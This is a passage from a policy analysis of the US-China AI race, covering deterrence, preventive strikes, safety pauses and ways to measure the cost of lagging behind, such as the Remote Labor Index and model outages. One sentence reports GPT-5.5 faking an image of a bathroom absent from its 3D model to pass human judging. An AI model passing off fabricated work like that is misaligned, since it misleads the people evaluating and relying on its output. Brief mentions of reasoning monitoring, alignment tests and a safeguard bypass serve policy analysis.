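Another problem, according to *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), is that if AI companies learned to resist hacking and other sabotage, deterrence would depend only on the threat of a missile strike, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that large data centres are hard to put underground, and that protecting them would slow a company down. But the United States has good reasons to protect its laboratories from Chinese spies, and that protection would also make this kind of deterrence more dangerous.

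A longer lead can therefore make an attack more likely. While China is three to eight months behind, it can expect to catch up, so it has little reason to risk a nuclear war. It would have a much stronger reason if it thought it was about to lose any chance of catching up. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless, but think this could change if one country's AI were visibly improving itself. They also warn that fear of falling behind could lead governments to let AI make nuclear launch decisions, or could turn a crisis over Taiwan, which makes many of the world's advanced chips, into a war.

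Americans have considered attacking too. A CNAS report by Jacob Stokes recommends that Washington run an exercise on when and how it might stop China from developing AGI. The report includes military strikes on Chinese data centres among the extreme options to consider if China seemed likely to develop it first.

### Preparing to come second

The United States could also try to make second place less dangerous. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the American AI industry more resilient and developing defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons. The strategy aims to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course AI takes, and to leave American leaders with as many options as possible afterwards. It doesn't aim to win the race or slow it down.

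Mazarr's alternative to MAIM also relies on resilience, which he compares to second-strike capability. A country that could still retaliate after an AI-assisted attack would have less to fear from a rival's breakthrough. He would add formal promises between rivals not to attack each other's AI projects, better intelligence on foreign AI, and enough investment to keep the United States from falling decisively behind.

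In RAND's game, these measures raise *B*, the value of coming second. If *B* rose from 20 to 60 while coming first was still worth 100, a country that accelerated alone would gain 8 and lose 10, so restraint would be stable. But this works only if *B* rises for both countries. American defences would not make China less afraid of coming second, and might make it more afraid.

CNAS divides the future into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is about to reach it, only one has it, and both have it. The risk of a preventive attack is probably highest in the second phase, when the follower can still hope to stop the leader. But CNAS warns that the phases may be hard to tell apart if AGI arrives gradually or outsiders can't observe it.

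CNAS doesn't think reaching the third phase would automatically make a country dominant. The leader would have to find valuable tasks that AGI could do more cheaply than the alternatives. AGI could then change the balance of power through economic growth, military capabilities or influence over what people read and believe. It could also hurt the leader if the leader lost control of it or it caused political upheaval at home. CNAS advises the United States to prepare to steal or reverse-engineer AGI if China gets it first. If that worked, the third phase would be short and coming second would do less harm, so it would be worth sacrificing less to come first.

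### Does a lead buy time for safety?

People who want a long lead argue that it would make AI development safer, because the leader could pause to work on safety, as Aschenbrenner proposed. Anthropic argues that a comfortable lead, like the one in its better scenario for 2028, would give the United States time to be careful and more power in negotiations.

Roussel and colleagues' model partly supports this. Countries that are nearly level will race unless they think a catastrophe would be very damaging. A country that is clearly ahead may choose to pause, because it will probably win anyway. But the follower may then race harder, since the pause gives it a chance to overtake. Racing carries a 15% risk of a catastrophe that harms both countries, so the leader could pause and still be harmed by the follower's racing.

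Rendall and colleagues point out that Aschenbrenner's plan depends on China not attacking before the American lead is secure. It also depends on an American government that wants to use its lead for safety, and they see little sign of that in the Trump administration. They add that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a would-be dictator in the United States.

Some precautions are possible with hardly any lead. Alexander estimates that the American safety laws under discussion when he wrote would add about 1% to the cost of training a model. These laws would make large developers publish safety policies, test for dangerous abilities and report serious incidents. He thinks the tests might cost a company $25 million, compared with $25 to $75 billion to train a model like GPT-6. That is at most 0.1% of the training cost, but people at AI companies told him delays and extra complexity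 could raise it to 1%. Stricter rules, such as outside audits, might add another 1%.

On Alexander's figures, if an American model would otherwise have ten times the compute of China's best model, safety rules would reduce that to about 9.8 times. By Greenblatt's formula, 2% less compute slows research by about 0.9%, or roughly three days a year. The rules could even lengthen the lead if they made companies protect their models better against theft.

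Stopping work uses up more of a lead than following those rules does. OpenAI paused training for two weeks after the Hugging Face breach. It held back certain larger training runs for longer, and restarted one of them on 28 August. A two-week halt would use up about 15% of the 93-day lead that Raschka measured in December.

On 7 August OpenAI also said it could not rule out "critical" cyber abilities in its next model, GPT-6 Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A model at that level could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that OpenAI might be the first leading company to publicly slow a model because of its cyber abilities. According to its safety overview, OpenAI used the time to isolate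 the model more strictly, encrypt saved copies, monitor the model's reasoning and add an alignment test that a model must pass before staff can use it. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that OpenAI released Astra to a limited group on 3 September, less than four weeks after announcing the slowdown.

Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that OpenAI then cancelled the planned October release of its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it fell short of company standards in alignment tests. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November instead. These delays hurt OpenAI more than they hurt the United States, because Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2 in the meantime.

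OpenAI's decisions show that a leading company will sometimes give up time for safety, but they don't show that it did so because of its lead over China. It slowed down after an incident and worrying test results, and its closest competitor was American. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic had insisted days before one of the pauses that its own safeguards were good enough for it to carry on. Both companies were also preparing to go public, which gave them another reason to worry about falling behind each other.

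Anthropic's decision to give Mythos Preview to defenders first is a better example of a national lead allowing time for safety. If a Chinese laboratory had already published the weights of an equally capable model, holding back Mythos Preview would have protected almost nobody.

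## What evidence would show how fast the costs grow?

Nobody directly measures the cost of being behind in AI. The best way would be to give some users the newest model and others a model six months older, compare how much work each group gets done, and repeat the experiment every few months. If the difference kept growing, that would show that the cost of a six-month lag was growing too. No one has run such an experiment, but tests on paid work come fairly close. Cases where users suddenly lose access to a model can also show what they miss.

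### Paid work that AI can finish

The Remote Labor Index (RLI), created by the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tests whether AI agents can do jobs that freelancers have already done for pay. Its 240 projects come from 358 freelancers on the website Upwork and include floor plans, 3D models, animated advertisements and data analysis. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the average project took freelancers 28.9 hours, though half took less than 11.5. The projects were worth $143,991 in total, or about $600 each.

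The agent gets the client's brief and files. Three human judges compare its work with the freelancer's, and the agent succeeds if most of them think a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The index leaves out physical labour, jobs that involve talking to the client, and jobs whose results take a long time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3%, up from 17.9% for Fable 5.1, according to Vonk's *Claude Fable 5.2 is out* (2026). Two other recent models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored about 21%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). The table shows how many projects per hundred a user would have lost at each stage with only the previous record-holder, and their value at $600 each.

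| New best model | Released | Success rate | Projects forgone per 100 | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 3.8% | 1.3 | $750 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 4.2% | 0.4 | $250 |
| GPT-5.5 | Spring 2026 | 6.3% | 2.1 | $1,250 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Spring 2026 | 8.3% | 2.1 | $1,250 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 15.8% | 7.5 | $4,500 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | 17.9% | 2.1 | $1,300 |
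| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | About 21% | 3 | $1,800 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | 41.3% | 20 | $12,000 |

The small steps could be chance, since two percentage points is only about five of the 240 projects. The last step is about 49 projects, far too many to be chance.

New models arrive at irregular intervals, so a fixed lag gives a better measure. In October 2025, a six-month lag could have meant at most 2.5 fewer completed projects per hundred, because the best agent completed only 2.5. In June 2026 the loss was 12 per hundred, the difference between the scores of Fable 5 and Opus 4.5. By November it was at least 33, because none of the tested models on sale in early May scored above 8.3% on the index.

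Some of the early rise came from changes to the test. In July the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* described a new set-up for GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. A second agent criticised the first one's work as a demanding client would, and the first agent then revised it. The spending limit per project also rose from $30 to $50, or to $150 for Fable 5. Older models might also have done better with these changes. The changes are less likely to explain the jump from 21% to 41.3%, because both figures come from the same table of results.

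Replacing the human judges with AI would save money but could make AI progress appear to speed up when it hasn't. The Center for AI Safety adjusted an AI judge until it agreed with people about older models, then tried it on newer ones. The AI judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom that wasn't in its 3D model, and a judge had to open the 3D file to notice.

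### What the missed work is worth

A user with an older model can still hire the freelancer, so they lose only the money that a better model would have saved. If each attempt costs $150, the limit for Fable 5, a hundred attempts cost $15,000. Fable 5 would produce about $9,500 worth of acceptable work, so it would be cheaper to hire freelancers for everything. Fable 5.2 would produce $24,800 worth, a saving of $9,800. Paying someone $50 to check each result would halve that saving.

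On these assumptions, AI saves nothing on an average project until it succeeds 25% of the time. The value of the best model can therefore stay at zero while its score climbs from 2.5% to 21%, and then rise quickly. Actual attempts often cost less than the limit, so AI would start to produce savings at a lower success rate.

The saving also depends on the size of the job. At $150 an attempt, Fable 5.2 is worth trying on projects that would cost more than about $360 to have a person do, compared with about $710 for a model that succeeds 21% of the time. Half of the projects in the index cost $200 or less, which is below both thresholds. The Center for AI Safety found that models did no worse on projects that had taken people longer, so the newest model may save the most on large, expensive jobs.

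### Rising value or an S-curve?

The index shows that the cost of a six-month lag rose steeply between October 2025 and November 2026. That rise can't continue on the same 240 projects, because no model can score more than 100%.

The odds of success (successes divided by failures) suggest when the cost might peak. They were 0.026 in October 2025, 0.19 in June 2026 and 0.70 in November, so they grew by about 30% a month both before and after June. When the odds grow steadily, the success rate follows an S-curve. If that growth continued, the cost of a six-month lag would peak at about 38 projects per hundred in March 2027, then fall to 24 by September 2027 and 7 by March 2028. These dates are very rough, because they rely on three scores and changing test conditions, and both September models fell below the curve. The cost will still fall eventually, even if it takes longer.

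To show that the value of a lead was still rising, researchers would need to keep adding projects that current models fail and that clients would pay for. If a six-month lag cost more in lost savings on the new projects than it ever had on the old ones, that would be strong evidence of growing costs. If models finished the old projects and the only harder ones were rare or of little value, the "good enough" side would be right about this kind of work.

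SemiAnalysis has built a benchmark, GDPx, that partly follows this approach. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes its 206 tasks, which cover eleven fields where its designers expect frontier models to matter most, including chip design, biology and trading, and deliberately leave out government and real estate. This selection makes GDPx useful for spotting new sources of value, but its results would exaggerate the cost of a lag for the whole economy. Kan and colleagues say Fable 5.2 is already not worth its price for many tasks.

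The index also can't yet measure the American lead over China, because Scale Labs' leaderboard has no models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai or Alibaba. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Fable 5.1 on Raschka's general index. If it also matched Fable 5.1's 17.9% on this one, someone limited to Chinese models would forgo about 23 projects in every hundred. Testing Kimi would replace this guess with a measurement, and repeating the test on each new Chinese model would show whether the number was growing.

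### When users lose a model

Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale on 9 June 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Three days later the US government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic complied by switching both models off for everyone. It believed the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but disputed that the method was dangerous. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and in a message quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day. The interruption lasted about 19 days.

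The size of users' loss depends on the measure. Opus 4.8 stayed available, and *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 scored only 3.5% higher than Opus 4.8 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. On the Remote Labor Index, Fable 5 finished almost twice as many projects as Opus 4.8. The Center for AI Safety is one user whose loss is known. It had tested Fable 5 on 218 of the 240 projects when the order came, according to the Chinese outlet Xinzhiyuan (2026). The eventual score of 15.8% was close to the 16.1% the center had already measured, so it lost time but got nearly the same result.

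There seem to be no public figures on how quickly other customers switched or how much less work they did. Even good figures would be weak evidence of the value of a long-established lead. Customers had used Fable 5 for only three days, too little time for many to come to depend on it, and many could switch to Opus 4.8 without changing supplier. Everyone also lost the model at once, so there was no unaffected group for comparison.

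Italy provides better evidence, though for a much weaker model. On 31 March 2023 its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there for four weeks. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), by the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, compared programmers in Italy with others in Europe. It found that the Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while more people used tools to get round the block. But a later version, with over 36,000 programmers, found that less experienced ones briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones got less done on routine tasks. The first result may therefore reflect disruption more than the model's value.

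China has been cut off for much longer. OpenAI blocked API access to its models there in July 2024, and Chinese companies offered to move its customers to their own models within days of the announcement. This shows how fast substitutes can appear, but not how much worse they were for the customers. Many Chinese users also found other ways to reach American models.

A future interruption could be more informative if researchers recorded work before, during and after it. Suppose companies that rely on a new model finish 110 tasks a day before losing it, 90 for the first three days afterward, and 104 from then on, while similar companies that never used it finish 100 throughout. The early fall to 90 would come mostly from switching models, and the lasting fall from 110 to 104, about 5%, from using a worse one. If the lasting fall were 5% in 2027 and 15% in 2029 among companies that relied equally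 on AI, the value of the newest model would be rising.

The next order to cut off foreign users might allow a better comparison. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI companies and their customers to consider whether they need controls that check users' nationality. A company with such controls could keep serving Americans, and researchers could compare them with the foreigners who lost access.

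### Other signs to watch

The next table sets out what would count for and against growing costs.

| Measurement | Late 2026 | Costs are growing if | Costs are not growing if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid work forgone with a model six months old | At least 33 projects per 100 | Savings forgone keep rising as testers add harder work | They shrink and valuable harder work is scarce |
| Work lost in an interruption | Unknown for Fable 5 | The lasting loss rises from one interruption to the next | Users recover fully within days |
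| Extra price buyers pay for the newest model over one six months older | No good data on actual spending | They pay a rising premium for each finished job | They move most work to older models |
| Time until Chinese models copy a new ability | About 3 months on general tasks, over 6 for the hardest exploits | It stays level or lengthens while new abilities gain value | It shrinks faster than their value rises |
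| Time from release to military use | Same day for some office tools, often over a year for weapons | Weapons get new models within the length of the lead | Testing still takes longer than the lead lasts |
| Feedback from use and investment | Four companies planned to spend about 2% of GDP | The leader's gains outpace the follower's copying | The follower improves as fast |

List prices are misleading because they also reflect the cost of running a model. Fable 5.2 costs 20% less per token than the older, weaker Fable 5.1. It costs twice as much per token as Opus 5.5 but can cost less per finished job. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) describes a coding test on which Fable 5.2 averaged $6.72 a task, while Opus 5.5 cost $12.82 to reach nearly the same score. At its highest effort setting, Fable 5.2 cost $44.70 a task and did worse than at the setting below.

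A more useful measure would be the share of work that customers send to the newest model when they could use a cheaper one. Anthropic itself recommends Opus 5.5 for most coding and office work. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) also reports using Opus 5.5 for most things and keeping Fable 5.2 for hard, long or complicated tasks. If the share of work that needs the newest model grew from, say, 5% to 30%, a lag would cost more even if the model's price never changed. Subscriptions complicate this measure because customers on monthly plans don't pay separately for each task.

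One piece of evidence is how quickly followers copy a leading model's abilities. On the Remote Labor Index, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed Fable 5's score after 86 days. Measuring the American lead over China requires the same count for Chinese models, for each ability. As with general estimates of the lead, the start date is uncertain because an unreleased model may have had the ability earlier. Each measurement also needs new tasks, because followers can train for well-known tests.

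**Military use.** Announcing that soldiers can use a model doesn't show that they use it much, as the light use of GenAI.mil suggests. A better measure would be how old the models in working American weapons, sensors and planning systems are compared with those in China's, but both governments keep much of this secret. A contract dispute can also delay a model for reasons unrelated to its usefulness.

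**Feedback.** Sytsma advises governments to watch for gaps between countries that stop closing and start widening, instead of waiting for a milestone such as AGI. He suggests three signals: how fast each country adopts AI, how heavily it invests in hardware, and how much its models improve through use. All three can rise in both countries at once, so only the differences between the countries matter. METR's estimate of how much faster research at Anthropic has become would be relevant if there were a matching estimate for a Chinese laboratory.

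Even the first signal, AI use, is hard to interpret. CSIS compares three surveys. In 2024, 83% of Chinese organisations and 65% of American ones said they used generative AI. A March 2025 survey found almost no difference, with 56% in Greater China and 57% in North America. Microsoft later estimated that 26% of working-age people in the United States used AI, compared with 15% in China, though China's larger population gave it 2.6 times as many users. America's higher rate of use may matter more for productivity, while China's larger number of users may matter more for learning from them. Some Americans also use Chinese open models, so a rise in American use wouldn't always strengthen American developers.

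### Why benchmark gaps can't measure costs

How much a gap of a few points on the ECI matters depends on where it falls on the scale. Fable 5.1 scores 166 and finishes 17.9% of the freelance projects. GPT-6 Astra scores three points higher and finishes about three more projects per hundred. Fable 5.2 scores five points higher than Astra and finishes 20 more per hundred. Each point added roughly one project per hundred in the first step and four in the second.

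More capability may also bring no extra finished work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes giving six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the standard it expects of an employee. An employer who needs work of that standard without corrections would gain nothing from using the best of the six instead of the worst, though one willing to correct the drafts might still benefit.

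Benchmarks also leave out what people would do without the better model. If a hospital can hire a specialist for $600, an AI that does the same job for $150 saves $450. If no specialist is available, the patient may go without treatment, and the same difference in benchmark scores is worth far more. In a cyberattack, the value of a better model depends on whether the defender has already fixed the flaw. Putting a price on a lead therefore requires measuring both the extra work the better model can do and the cost of the next best way to get that work done.
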